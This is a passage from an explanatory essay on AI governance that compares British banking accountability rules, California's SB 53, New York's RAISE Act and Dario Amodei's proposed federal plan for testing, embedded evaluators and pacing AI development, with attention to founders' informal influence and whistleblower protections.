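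Firms also complain about the paperwork. In 2025 the British government and the regulators proposed reforms that they hoped would eventually halve the burden. Some of the paperwork is hard to avoid, since an outdated responsibilities map is useless when something goes wrong. But AI companies reorganise more often than banks. OpenAI changed who ran its products several times in 2026, and a rule requiring approval for each change could leave important posts empty for months.

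British banking law goes further than the EU's code in reaching people without an executive post. Parliament defined management to include taking part in decisions about how a firm carries on its affairs, whatever the person's title. Regulators specify which functions need approval, and one of these functions covers employees and officers of a bank's parent company who have significant influence over how the bank is run. Brin is a director of Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google develops Gemini, so a similar rule for AI could well apply to him.

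Separately, a person needs approval as a controller before acquiring 10% or more of a British bank's votes, or a smaller stake that brings significant influence over its management. The imaginary founder would need approval in both versions of the case. The regulators would mainly examine the founder's reputation and finances, and their approval would not make the founder responsible for particular decisions. Even so, the founder could not vote them out, and they would be a forum in Mark Bovens's sense, able to ask questions and impose consequences.

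### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

No American state requires AI companies to name a responsible person for each risk in this way. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out its safety processes, but the company chooses those practices. The company must also regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, which is useful because a founder's influence may never show up in a public release.

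Under SB 53, a developer may not punish certain employees for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, as OpenAI already did with its hotline, and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. They must also share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

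These rules can reveal an untitled person's influence, because an employee can report a danger whoever caused it. If an employee accused Brin, Google would have to withhold the report from him, even though he is a director. But the rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who lost chips to a founder's favourite project would usually have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not reports of dangerous conduct that is legal.

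SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Reports to an outside evaluator such as METR aren't covered, so the law might give little help to Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, even if his account is right. The EU's code has a similar gap. One of its examples of a healthy risk culture is a company not retaliating against people who give information about systemic risks to "competent authorities", which don't include private evaluators.

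New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, which they did in 2026. Large developers will have to publish a framework that covers their internal governance, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Developers must also tell that office who owns them, so a founder with a large stake could at least appear on a regulator's list. The act adds no whistleblower protections, so employees in New York depend on the state's general labour law.

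Both states can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, and New York can fine it up to $3 million for a repeated one. For companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the publicity would probably do more harm than the fine.

### Amodei's plan for evaluators inside the labs

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a federal law that would go much further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) names five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of progress across the industry.

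*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes Amodei's proposal. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could then block a release, or even internal training and use, under what Amodei calls a "well-defined administrative process". Evaluators embedded in each company would have "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

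Much of Amodei's plan would apply to founders, even though it doesn't single them out, because its rules attach to activities rather than positions. If a company has to satisfy the government before training a model, that requirement applies whether the chief executive or a founder without a title wants the training. A rule that applies before training is also better timed than one about releases, which could miss the kind of internal self-improvement work that Brin reportedly backed. Amodei would make a company wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic now observes its own 14-day wait after training each model.

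Embedded evaluators might learn about informal authority the way employees do, by noticing whose requests everyone treats as urgent, which no organisation chart would show. But they would depend on staff feeling free to talk to them, and the dismissals at OpenAI have made that less certain. An evaluator who reported only to the chief executive would be of little use against a founder whom the chief executive is afraid to contradict. Evaluators would need a direct line to a regulator or to independent directors, and clear rules about what employees may tell them.

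In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's earlier essay, asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself and pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. The objection is weaker against the November plan, which would give the government the power to block a model. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one careless company could endanger everyone. But Anthropic would still benefit if the rules matched what it already does, so legislators have good reason to take advice from people who don't work for any of the AI companies.

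*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan has had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, have promised to make AI legislation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.
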